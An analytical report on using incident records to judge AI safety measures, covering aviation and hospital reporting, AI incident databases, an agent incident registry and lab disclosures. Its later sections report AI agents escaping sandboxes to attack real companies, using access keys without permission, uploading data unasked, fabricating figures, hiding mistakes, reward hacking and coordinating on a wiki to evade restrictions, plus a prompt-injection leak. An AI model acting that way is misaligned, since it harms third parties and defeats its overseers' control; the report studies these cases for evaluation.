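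The size of the effect is less certain because, over the same decades, air traffic control systems gained low-altitude alarms, navigation improved and airlines trained crews to avoid this type of accident. A narrow category helps separate the effect of terrain warnings from that of general improvements, such as more reliable engines, but not from that of other measures against the same type of crash. Comparing similar aircraft with and without the equipment in the same years would help, though airlines that installed it early may also have trained their crews better. Such crashes are also so rare that even a large difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

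### Why voluntary reports make a poor outcome

The TWA crash also exposed a gap in how airlines shared warnings. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United told its own pilots but had no established channel for telling TWA's. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976, now provides such a channel. Pilots, controllers and others send in confidential reports of hazards and mistakes, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within 10 days.

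NASA states that ASRS reports cannot establish the total frequency of events or a stable trend, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) mentions in explaining the limits of its own catalogue of AI agent failures. Pilots at one airport may report more near collisions than pilots at another simply because they know the reporting system better. If the FAA introduced equipment that detected more altitude errors, more pilots would have reason to report their errors to avoid a penalty, even if they flew exactly as before.

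The reports do set a minimum for the number of incidents. If 800 pilots report separate altitude errors in a year, at least about 800 such errors occurred. But if 600 pilots report them the next year, the actual number of errors could have fallen, risen or stayed the same.

Hospitals have the same problem, and researchers have measured how large it can be. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global trigger tool' shows that adverse events in hospitals may be ten times greater ...*, used three detection methods on the same 795 admissions at three American hospitals known for their safety work. Together, the methods found 393 adverse events:

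| Method | Adverse events found | Share of all those found |
|---|---|---|
| Review of records with a trigger tool | 354 | 90% |
| Automated search of billing and discharge data | 35 | 9% |
| Voluntary reports by staff | 4 | 1% |

If staff always reported 1% of harms, that share would cancel out of a before-and-after comparison, but even a small change in it would outweigh the effect of most safety measures. If staff reported 2% instead, the number of reports would double while patients suffered as much harm as before. Even with a constant share, reports would accumulate slowly. A hospital would need 49 reports beforehand to detect a halving of all harms, which means about 4,900 harms and, at the rate in this study, roughly 10,000 admissions.

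The 1% figure comes from three hospitals and doesn't apply everywhere. The total it is based on is probably too low, because record reviews miss harms that nobody documented. The sample also doesn't cover near misses, which staff may report even when they leave no trace in a patient's record. In some fields, people report nearly every incident, as they do when commercial aircraft hit wildlife. According to Wei and Heim, the FAA collects reports of these strikes from at least 10 sources besides its central system. Air traffic employees alone contributed 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. With coverage that high, the recorded share can't rise much, but it could fall if one of the sources stopped contributing.

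### When more reports are good news

Hospital managers often welcome an increase in incident reports. Chopra and Shojania write that experts widely regard it as a sign of a better institutional culture, because the number of reports depends more on the willingness to report than on the amount of harm. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 errors a year and its staff report 5% of them, or 50. After the hospital stops blaming people for honest mistakes, staff report 15% of errors, and the hospital learns enough from the reports to reduce errors to 800 a year. It now receives 120 reports a year, although it has become safer.

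An increase in reported incidents could equally mean that the hospital has become more dangerous. If managers always interpret a rise as more open reporting and a fall as better safety, no result could count against them.

*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) tested whether hospitals that report more incidents are safer. It analysed about 5.9 million reports from acute hospitals in England, 70% of which described incidents that caused no harm. Reporting rates were not significantly associated with death rates or patient satisfaction. Hospitals with more litigation claims per bed tended to file fewer reports, which could mean that hospitals that report more provide better care, or that fear of being sued discourages staff from reporting incidents.

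These results do not show that reporting is worthless. Hospital death rates depend on many things besides errors, such as how ill the patients are, so they are a rather insensitive test of whether reporting helps. The study also compared different hospitals rather than tracking what happened when one hospital improved its reporting. But the study gives regulators no good reason to rank hospitals by the number of reports, whether they prefer a high number or a low one.

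Ranking hospitals this way could also damage the reporting system. Wei and Heim note that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, since the threat of fines deters people from reporting voluntarily. The share of incidents that get recorded would probably fall once managers started to treat a low number of reports as success.

Reports are much better for discovering hazards than for measuring them. One detailed account of a confusing approach chart is enough to justify correcting the chart, even if nobody knows how many pilots misread it. Reports can also help identify which category to measure later. If several nurses describe mixing up two similar packages, a hospital can change the packaging and check random samples of doses for that error before and after. The result does not depend on how willing the nurses are to report.

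### What the convincing cases have in common

The catheter studies and, to a lesser extent, the evidence on terrain warnings are persuasive because researchers could define the outcome by what the measure was meant to prevent, and knew how much opportunity there had been for it to occur. In both fields, people whose own work was not under scrutiny usually did the counting, using evidence such as laboratory results or flight recorders. The English programme shows that this is still not enough if people can change how readily they look for incidents. It would have helped if every unit had tested blood by the same rule throughout, or had at least reported the number of tests alongside the number of infections.

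A comparison with places that did not yet have the measure is just as important. Keystone and Matching Michigan reported falls of similar size, and only the comparison between staggered groups showed that the fall in England might have happened anyway. Researchers also have to check what people in both groups actually do. If the waiting group has already adopted the practice, researchers should expect to find no difference, even if the practice works very well.

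Such measurement requires permanent staff and a shared system. Pronovost and colleagues could measure infections across 67 hospitals because the United States already had a federally funded surveillance system and trained infection-control staff. They noted that most other patient safety problems had nothing similar. England began to build a standard national system after Matching Michigan, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*.

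Sharing data was also the only way to record enough infections in a reasonable time. The median Michigan unit had two infections a quarter, so on its own it would have needed about six years of baseline data to detect a halving of its infection rate.

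## What can public AI incident databases show about safety measures?

Laboratories hold most of the evidence about their own incidents, so outsiders who want to know whether AI systems are becoming safer usually start with news reports. Public databases collect reports of AI failures and sort them into categories. The databases have no measure of exposure comparable to the catheter-day, and their contents depend largely on what journalists choose to cover.

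### Where the incidents come from

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects alleged harms and near harms involving AI systems. Anyone can submit a report with supporting sources, usually news articles, and editors review it. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) counted 1,256 incidents up to November 2025, supported by 6,163 news reports. The AIID's incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 and have since reached at least 1786. The numbering may have gaps, so the total is probably around 1,700.

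Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that editors added 109 incidents between February and April 2026. Atherton's following roundup reports 148 for the next three months, an increase of 36%. This increase would not by itself show that a safety measure a company introduced at the end of April had failed, because some of the new entries describe much older events, and some arrived in clusters, such as a collection of reports from Kosovo. Sorting incidents by the date they happened would help, although the latest months would look safer than they were until editors added the remaining incidents.

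The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software gathers news reports in near real time and groups them into incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, in which harm could have occurred. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent tenfold rise, but after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Checking the monitor's totals is also laborious, because users can download only 100 results at a time.

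The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents and definitions from AIID, according to *How is AI harming us?* by the MIT AI Risk Repository, the research project behind the tracker. A language model then labels the incidents. A trend that appears in both AIID and the tracker therefore has only one source.

### What the taxonomies record

Coders have applied four main schemes to incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group in Washington, designed one that focuses on harm. According to the AIID's *CSETv1 Charts*, an event counts as AI harm only if someone or something was harmed and coders can link the harm directly to an AI system's behaviour. Coders also record the sector, how independently the system operated, and whether the event happened during a test.

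*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) describes Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), a taxonomy that covers the technical causes of incidents. Coders record what the system was for, which technology it used and why it failed, and mark each label "known" or "potential".

The other two schemes come from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The causal taxonomy records whether a human, an AI or something else caused the problem, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts incidents into subdomains by type of risk, such as fraud or toxic content. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 23 subdomains, and the tracker now uses 24.

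In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The AI Incident Database lists the crash as *Incident 4* and labels it under all four schemes. The two MIT rows below give the database's own labels. The CSET and GMF rows apply those schemes' definitions as an illustration.

| Scheme | Question | Labels for the Uber crash |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | What harm occurred, and in what setting? | A death; transport sector; a developer's test in real-world conditions; the car drove itself while a person watched and could take over |
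| GMF | What failed technically? | Goal: autonomous driving. Method: neural network (potential). Cause: software unprepared for pedestrians outside a crossing (known) |
| MIT causal | Who or what caused it, was it intentional, and when? | AI; unintentional; after deployment |
| MIT domain | What type of risk was it? | Lack of capability or robustness |

None of the four has an obvious place for the distracted operator or the inadequate risk assessment and oversight. The CSET label shows that a person was supposed to be watching, but not that she was looking away. In the MIT causal taxonomy, the coder chose "AI", which leaves the operator out of the record, but choosing "human" would have left out the software. A company that responded to the crash by putting a second operator in each car could not use any of these labels to find the incidents it was trying to prevent.

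Classification schemes also label timing differently. A car that its developer was still testing counts as "after deployment" in one scheme and as a test in another. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that only 2% of incidents are labeled "pre-deployment", which would be about 34 in the whole database. That leaves very few incidents for evaluating safety measures for the testing stage.

GMF labels depend on how much information becomes public, and most AI incidents never receive an investigation like the one into Uber's fatal 2018 crash. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn't Programmed to Spot Jaywalkers* (Beene and Levin, 2019) draws on more than 400 pages that investigators released 20 months after the crash. Until then, a careful coder could probably have marked the software's inability to recognize jaywalkers only as "potential".

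When reports contain little about an incident's cause, GMF coders look at similar incidents. Pittaras and McGregor give the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The coders compared this with other translation errors in the database and with what experts know about such systems, and inferred causes including limited training data. This is a sensible way to form a hypothesis, but if coders base new labels partly on old ones, an early guess can spread through the database, and a count of that cause will partly reflect what coders expected to find.

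Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) considered the MIT causal taxonomy too coarse. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, they coded 499 incidents by hand using 14 types of failure, which cover some human causes, such as malicious use and other problems with how people used a system. When a report did not make clear whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they coded the incident as though that decision had been wrong. Their data are useful for mapping risks, but they include some harm that may never have happened.

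### How much each scheme covers

CSET's chart of sectors contains 268 labels, so its coders have probably covered about a sixth of today's database. Only 174 of those labels belong to incidents that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. Applying that definition removes 2 of the 16 incidents in law enforcement but 9 of the 15 in education, so the choice of count could substantially change a comparison between sectors.

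GMF covered 41 incidents in 2023, or 12.4% of the database at that time. Slightly more than half of the labels were only "potential".

Sources disagree about whether the MIT schemes have been applied to all of AIID. Sidhu and colleagues write that nobody has applied any taxonomy to the full database, but according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the company Arcola AI has classified every incident with a language-model pipeline. Sidhu and colleagues may have been referring to the labels on AIID's own website. If the repository is right, the only labels that cover the whole database were produced by a language model.

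### Can a language model do the coding?

Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, and their work then goes through peer review. This is a good procedure, but the charts don't include a kappa or any other measure of the annotators' agreement.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of the MIT tracker's pipeline. In response to a first request, the language model Claude produced a summary, a list of harms and the taxonomy labels. In response to a second, it rated the severity of the harms using only that structured list, because commentary in the original articles had led to errors. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had severity ratings one or two points away from a human's, and that a few were much further off. Mylius advised readers to treat any trends as illustrative until further checks were done.

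The MIT team has since run a pilot that compares the model's labels for 10 incidents with a consensus of human experts (MIT AI Risk Repository, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). With so few incidents, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100% even if it labelled nine of them correctly. The sample also contained at least one incident from each of the seven risk domains, so rare types made up a larger share of it than they do of the database.

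De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues report much better results with a larger sample. They asked GPT-5 which of 100 incidents had happened at work. The kappa between two researchers was 0.79, but between the model and their consensus it was only 0.66. After the team studied the model's errors and rewrote the instructions, kappa rose to 0.85 on the same 100 incidents. On a second question, about which job tasks the AI was performing, the same procedure raised kappa from 0.76 to 0.97.

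These final figures are probably too high, because the team had rewritten the instructions to fix errors on the same incidents it then used for the test. A fresh sample would have been a fairer check. For the question about job tasks, the researchers also judged answers the model had already given, and it is easier to agree with a plausible answer than to reach the same one independently.

An important advantage of machine coding is that a model can reclassify the whole database when the categories change, which would be tedious for people. But Mylius's tool used the latest version of Claude Sonnet, so a trend could appear simply because a newer model labelled the newer incidents. An analyst can avoid this by running one fixed version on the incidents from every year.

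### Shares that fall for the wrong reason

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the proportion of incidents due to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the proportion involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year. As with the US Navy's figures on rule-breaking, the first proportion could have fallen simply because other incidents became more common, rather than because testing improved or models became more reliable.

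### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to use such incomplete records. The analyst first writes a monitoring question that specifies who is at risk of what, then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The analyst preferably uses direct measurements. If there are none, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts, and gives up if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The incident databases provide a lower bound on the harm.

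The two trends together lead to one of four trajectories, unless the evidence is too weak to classify.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for those still at risk |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the current strategy |

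Their main example is the estimate of how many harmful replies chatbots gave to Americans who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They began with the number of Americans using chatbots each week, which they estimated had grown from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had stated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that percentage to every chatbot in every month, which gave the totals of 4 million and 12 million relevant conversations.

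The estimate of the harmful share is based on OpenAI's tests of its own models. It assumes that 60% of replies were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, and 8% from October, after a further update. Harm therefore grew more slowly than exposure, which makes the trajectory "mitigating".

They then ran a simulation to allow for errors in these estimates, treating the harm figures as uncertain by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". The two factors were rough judgements, so these percentages are less precise than they look.

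OpenAI's tests used "challenging" conversations, so the true share of harmful replies was probably lower than 60%. Comparing whole years also doesn't show when the change happened. On these figures, nothing improved in the first seven months of 2025, and nearly all the progress came with two model changes.

### Why "mitigating" does not mean that a safeguard worked

Mengesha and colleagues write that a mitigating trajectory suggests existing safeguards are working. That is a reasonable first guess, but the overall share of harmful conversations can also fall because people switch to a safer chatbot, even if no chatbot has improved. Suppose chatbot A gives harmful replies in 60% of relevant conversations and chatbot B in 20%. If A's share of the conversations drops from three-quarters to one-quarter, the overall harmful share falls from 50% to 30%.

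The researchers applied OpenAI's percentages to every company, so they could not have detected such a shift. They acknowledge that this method could hide differences between products and between age groups. Many of the best-known cases involve teenagers, who are particularly drawn to chatbots that play a character and tend to agree with them.

OpenAI's model tests are better evidence of improvement than the trajectory built on them, if each model faced comparable conversations. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so even a perfect comparison of the two could not show which change caused any improvement. To measure a particular safeguard's effect, OpenAI would have to test the same model with and without it.

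Deliberate misuse is even harder to assess with this framework. Mengesha and colleagues labeled trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassifiable because attackers do not announce their attempts and most failed attacks go unreported. News reports might therefore not show the effect of a measure that blocked 90% of scams.

### Counting what people did afterwards

For *When AI Fails, What Works* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues searched 9,705 news articles for responses to AI incidents. The articles came from several incident collections, including the OECD monitor. A language model found explicit responses in 6,893 of them.

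The team sorted these responses using an MIT taxonomy of 23 types of risk mitigation, which other researchers had compiled from published frameworks. Many responses did not fit, so the team added nine types in four new categories: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial and market controls, and avoidance and denial. Of the 23,994 labels the articles received, 9,629 (40%) belonged to the new types.

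These numbers show how people responded to incidents. Despite the paper's title, the researchers did not measure whether the responses worked. "Avoidance and denial" is on the list because companies often respond that way. An article that mentions a new content filter usually appears within days of the incident, before anyone could know whether similar incidents became rarer. Safeguards that prevent incidents seldom make the news. Because the team counted labels in articles, a widely covered incident can also count many times, and the Uber crash has 25 reports in AIID.

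The results are still useful as a list of measures to evaluate. An analyst could look up when a company restricted a feature, define the incidents the restriction should have prevented, and compare their rates before and after. The articles would supply the date and the mechanism, but the analyst would need another source for the rates.

### A registry for AI agents

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR), which is separate from the catalogue of agent incidents kept by the research organisation METR, records much more about how each failure happened. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of source and merged 602 candidates into 487 records, covering disclosures from 2022 to early September 2026. They separate real harm from demonstrations. For example, they recorded real harm in July 2025, when a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated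 instructions not to change anything. Theyaclassified researchers' finding that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data as a demonstration, because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
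| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 cases, or 38%. If researchers had published another 200 harmless demonstrations, that share would have fallen to 27% without agents being any safer. The share also depends heavily on a few sources. Among the 336 cases in which a generative AI agent took the action, 24% involved real harm, but excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records raises that figure to 40%.

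AIR also has data on a safety measure that requires a person to approve an agent's important actions. Real harm occurred in 8% of cases involving agents that needed approval and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But nearly all the cases with an approval step were vulnerability reports or demonstrations, which rarely involve harm whatever the agent's design. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted for this across the full registry, the figures were 41% and 45%. Some groups in the adjustment had only one or two cases, so the adjusted figures can't show that approval steps are useless.

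For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show how the safeguards performed. The remaining records probably make safeguards look less effective than they are. If a filter stops 990 of 1,000 attacks and someone publishes three of the ten that succeed, the registry will contain three failures of the filter and no successes. Kumar and colleagues state that AIR cannot be used to estimate failure rates or how well controls work. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues report no figure for agreement between coders.

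AIR can reveal gaps in safety tests. In each of InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases for AI agents, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. AIR contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as agents running destructive commands. A developer who tested a new safeguard only on InjecAgent would not learn whether it prevents such failures.

### Design errors at work

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues tried to trace incidents to design decisions. They found that 286 of the 1,256 AIID incidents had happened at work, and matched 214 of these to specific job tasks. They asked 202 workers and 197 developers what an AI system should be like for such tasks, using 12 pairs of opposite traits such as practical and imaginative. They then used GPT-5 to judge from news reports whether the system had shown a trait that workers did not want, and whether the incident would still have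 happened if the system had shown the opposite trait.

By this method, unwanted traits contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents, or 83.6%. The figure depends heavily on how broad the traits are. The most common mismatch was a system that was too "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise", which appeared in 58.8% of the affected tasks. Nearly any factual error could count as a lack of precision, so a high percentage was likely. A language model also judged what would have happened otherwise from news reports, and nobody reran the systems to check.

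The team attributes about three-quarters of the affected tasks to developers' design choices. But the developers in the survey may not have built any of the systems that failed. If they generally preferred faster systems to more explainable ones, that is weak evidence about why a particular company designed its product as it did.

The study does point to one type of incident that would make a good target category. Legal tools were often too "imaginative", meaning that they invented court cases. A company that began verifying every citation automatically could count the court filings in which its tool had cited a nonexistent case. Judges and opposing lawyers would do much of the detecting, and checking whether a case is real is easy. But public databases do not record how many filings used the tool, and judges who have heard about the problem may now check citations more often. The company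 would need its own usage figures and a random sample of filings that it checked in the same way before and after the change.

### Exclusive, exhaustive and still informative?

Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether categories can be exclusive (no incident fits two) and exhaustive (every incident fits one) without becoming too coarse. The MIT domain taxonomy illustrates this question. Its seventh domain covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, but according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the overwhelming majority of incidents in that domain fall into the single subdomain "lack of capability or robustness". This subdomain includes the Uber crash and would probably include a warehouse robot dropping a box, though a better pedestrian detector could prevent only the crash. The domain for socioeconomic and environmental harm has never contained more than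 three incidents in a year. The taxonomy started as a classification of possible risks, and slow damage to jobs or the climate rarely produces a single event for a newspaper to report.

Finer schemes tend not to be both exclusive and exhaustive. GMF coders assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each incident, so those categories are not exclusive. AIR sorts the ways an incident can begin into eight families, but 113 of its 487 records are under "other". The list is therefore exhaustive only in a formal sense, because an analyst can learn almost nothing from "other" about which safeguard might have helped.

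Recording each possible cause separately avoids much of this, provided that coders can answer "yes," "no" or "unknown." But in public data, "unknown" would often be the most common answer, as it already is for the performance of safeguards in AIR. Reporters seldom learn whether an engineer was rushed or who approved a test. This missing information probably limits outsiders more than the design of the categories does.

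## What do AI laboratories record and disclose about their own incidents?

A laboratory can read its transcripts, question its staff and count its test runs, so its records could contain much of what news reports leave out, but outsiders see only what it publishes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of their incidents since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. So far, each company has largely decided for itself which events to disclose, what to call them and how long to wait before publishing.

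### How OpenAI decides what to publish

According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI called its earlier disclosures of misalignment ad hoc. It had often waited until it could report several cases together, or had added them to the system card, the document that accompanies a new model. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI replaced this practice with the procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and published six case reports alongside it.

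Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, explain how the procedure works. Any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

- "ready for disclosure", with publication within six business days;
- "minor investigation", with publication within 12 business days;
- "larger investigation", which takes longer and is generally for complex cases involving other organisations.

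Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can take the case to senior leadership. OpenAI may issue a first notice before finishing its investigation, although legal and security obligations can delay the details. Each report covers what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. Knowing how the behaviour was discovered is particularly useful for evaluation, because it could help an analyst separate the incidents that a new monitor caught from those that people would have noticed anyway.

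Cases are assigned to tracks according to how much work remains before publication, not what went wrong. Suppose two agents upload files to the internet through the same gap in a sandbox, one to an anonymous hosting site and the other to a company's server. The second upload may go on the slow track because it involves another organisation, although the same safety measure would have prevented both.

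Counts of published cases are therefore likely to underrepresent serious incidents from the most recent months. If a laboratory introduced a safety measure in October and someone compared the published cases at the end of the year, the count would include complex cases from the summer but not similar ones from November that were still under investigation. The measure would appear to have reduced the worst incidents.

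The six cases are quite different from one another. The right-hand column below is an illustration, not OpenAI's own analysis.

| What the models did | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore developers' messages into summaries of its own work; OpenAI found 27 such summaries | Different training, or a check on summaries before the model reuses them |
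| During training, GPT-5.6 Sol models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data | Different training, or the same check on summaries |
| A model used an exposed access key without permission to look for earnings figures, failed to get them and made them up | A control on access keys, for the first half only |
| Models uploaded a data file and an image to public hosting sites, without asking the user, to obtain a citation or an image search | A block on uploads |
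| Models exchanged answers through an internal software repository, across training samples meant to be separate | Stricter separation between samples |
| Cooperating agents shared a workbook through a public hosting site, although their instructions allowed only local files | A sealed network, or a block on uploads |

Of the six incidents, only the workbook case could clearly have been prevented by checking that sandboxes were sealed. In the citation and image-search cases, the tasks seem to have needed web access, so OpenAI could have blocked uploads but not the whole connection. If a laboratory counted all six incidents as "misalignment", the category would be too broad for judging any one of these measures.

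OpenAI also took a long time to find and publish some of these cases. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered both the access-key case and the upload made for a citation on 25 May. It published them 114 days later. The upload happened in October 2025, about seven months before OpenAI discovered it. Under the new deadlines, a simple case discovered in late May would come out in early June. The number of published cases could therefore rise sharply after September 2026 even if the models behave no worse.

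According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI described its reports of misalignment incidents as individual instances and an initial set, not a full account of known cases. It does not present them as a measure of how often such incidents occur.

### The wiki incident

OpenAI wrote the framework after outsiders discovered an incident it had known about but not disclosed. In May, a swarm of its agents turned a German wiki for software developers into a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the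 next day.

OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the activity because it did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Applied as a general rule, either reason would distort a record of incidents.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a procedure for critical safety incidents that runs from detection and triage to external reporting, but OpenAI did not yet have criteria for unauthorised activity that fell short of a security breach. After OpenAI classified the wiki episode as misalignment rather than a breach, none of its own rules required it to publish what had happened. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the European code of practice that OpenAI signed has a similar gap, because its deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm.

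Whether misbehaviour counts as a breach depends on what access the agents needed. If the wiki had required a password and the agents had stolen one, the same coordination would probably have counted as a security incident. If a laboratory then introduced a measure that stopped its agents stealing passwords, and they moved to sites that anyone can edit, its published incidents would fall to zero while the agents coordinated as much as before.

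The other reason, that OpenAI had reported similar behaviour before, makes sense for a company that wants to tell researchers about new problems. But a record that includes only new kinds of behaviour doesn't show how often each kind occurs. If one kind of misbehaviour occurred 40 times before a safety measure and 20 times after it, such a record would contain only the first of those 60 occurrences.

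OpenAI's new framework at least provides a place for such cases. But public disclosure still depends on the company's own staff, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has its limits. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software package service RubyGems, only after third parties reported them.

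### One episode or thousands of events

Published accounts give different sizes for the wiki incident. SiliconANGLE reports roughly 17,000 posts, The Next Web more than 15,000 edits, and a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) nearly 20,000 messages on public websites. These figures may count slightly different things, but all describe what OpenAI treats as a single episode.

The Hugging Face attack raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI says that models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI and two independent organisations published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026). One of these organisations, the AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files,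 and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). A record could therefore list the attack as one incident, as about 700 (one per participating agent) or as more than 70,000 (one per message or file).

Counting every message in an incident gives a laboratory hardly any more evidence than counting the incident once. Suppose a laboratory recorded 17,000 posts in the spring, introduced a safety measure, and recorded none in the summer. Chance could hardly explain the difference if the posts were independent. But one post led to the next, so the laboratory has one episode before the measure and none after it. That is little evidence that the measure worked, because a single episode could easily have fallen in the spring even if the measure had no effect. It would be better to count the separate test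 or training runs in which agents started such a board, provided that agents in one run could not read what those in another had written.

Message counts are still useful, because a monitor that stopped an episode after 50 posts would limit the damage even if the number of episodes stayed the same. A laboratory could record the size of each episode as a separate attribute and use it to judge such measures.

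METR and OpenAI also had to decide what kind of failure the attack was. OpenAI identified four patterns: reward hacking (cheating to get a high score), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Both accounts describe the behaviour of the models rather than of the people who ran the test, although the attack was also a failure of isolation.

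Outside investigators can check a company's classification only if they see the evidence. In his letter, Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had restricted METR's and Redwood Research's access to information, and requested a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment. He also referred to an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that related incidents had been happening internally for a while. If the employee is right, the published incidents were already an incomplete record before the wiki came to light.

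### Anthropic's July incidents and their second label

Anthropic began reviewing its evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The next day it found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. If OpenAI had not disclosed the attack, Anthropic's record for those months might well have shown no such incidents, and anyone using it as a baseline would have concluded that there were none to prevent.

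All three incidents happened during exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

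Anthropic first labelled the incident "closer to a harness and operational failure", reasoning that the models took real systems for part of the exercise because they had been wrongly told they had no internet access. By 9 September, Anthropic had concluded that this explanation relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the outputs from the incident one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic called this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other new label, recklessness, covers a model that keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

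The two labels call for different remedies. For an operational failure, the remedies are checks on every connection before a test, live monitoring of the logs, prompts that list the systems in scope, and stricter requirements for outside partners. Biased reasoning and recklessness require changes in training and new tests before release. Anthropic is working on both sets of remedies because the September assessment added causes without removing the original one.

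How a laboratory labels an incident also affects where else it expects problems. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access, as Anthropic noted. Checking for open connections could not have prevented that incident, but making the model less inclined to reckless behaviour might have.

In July, Anthropic suggested that its more advanced models might be responding better, because only the newest of the three had stopped on its own. In its September reassessment, it wrote that this may have been luck, since the same model usually continued when researchers re-ran it from points in the transcript. Anthropic also found Mythos 5's behaviour the most worrying, which is compatible with its earlier view that the Opus 4.7 incident had the most serious impact.

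### Searching for incidents nobody noticed

Anthropic relied on an AI agent for its July search because it had about 141,000 transcripts to cover and wanted to disclose quickly. As a result, it missed the January incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing material for an outside review by METR.

In the later scan of about 481 million transcripts, software first flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. This is a sensible way to look for more incidents like the known ones, but it is less suited to finding other kinds. For example, models that misused an internal repository as a message board, as OpenAI's did, might never produce a web address for the software to find.

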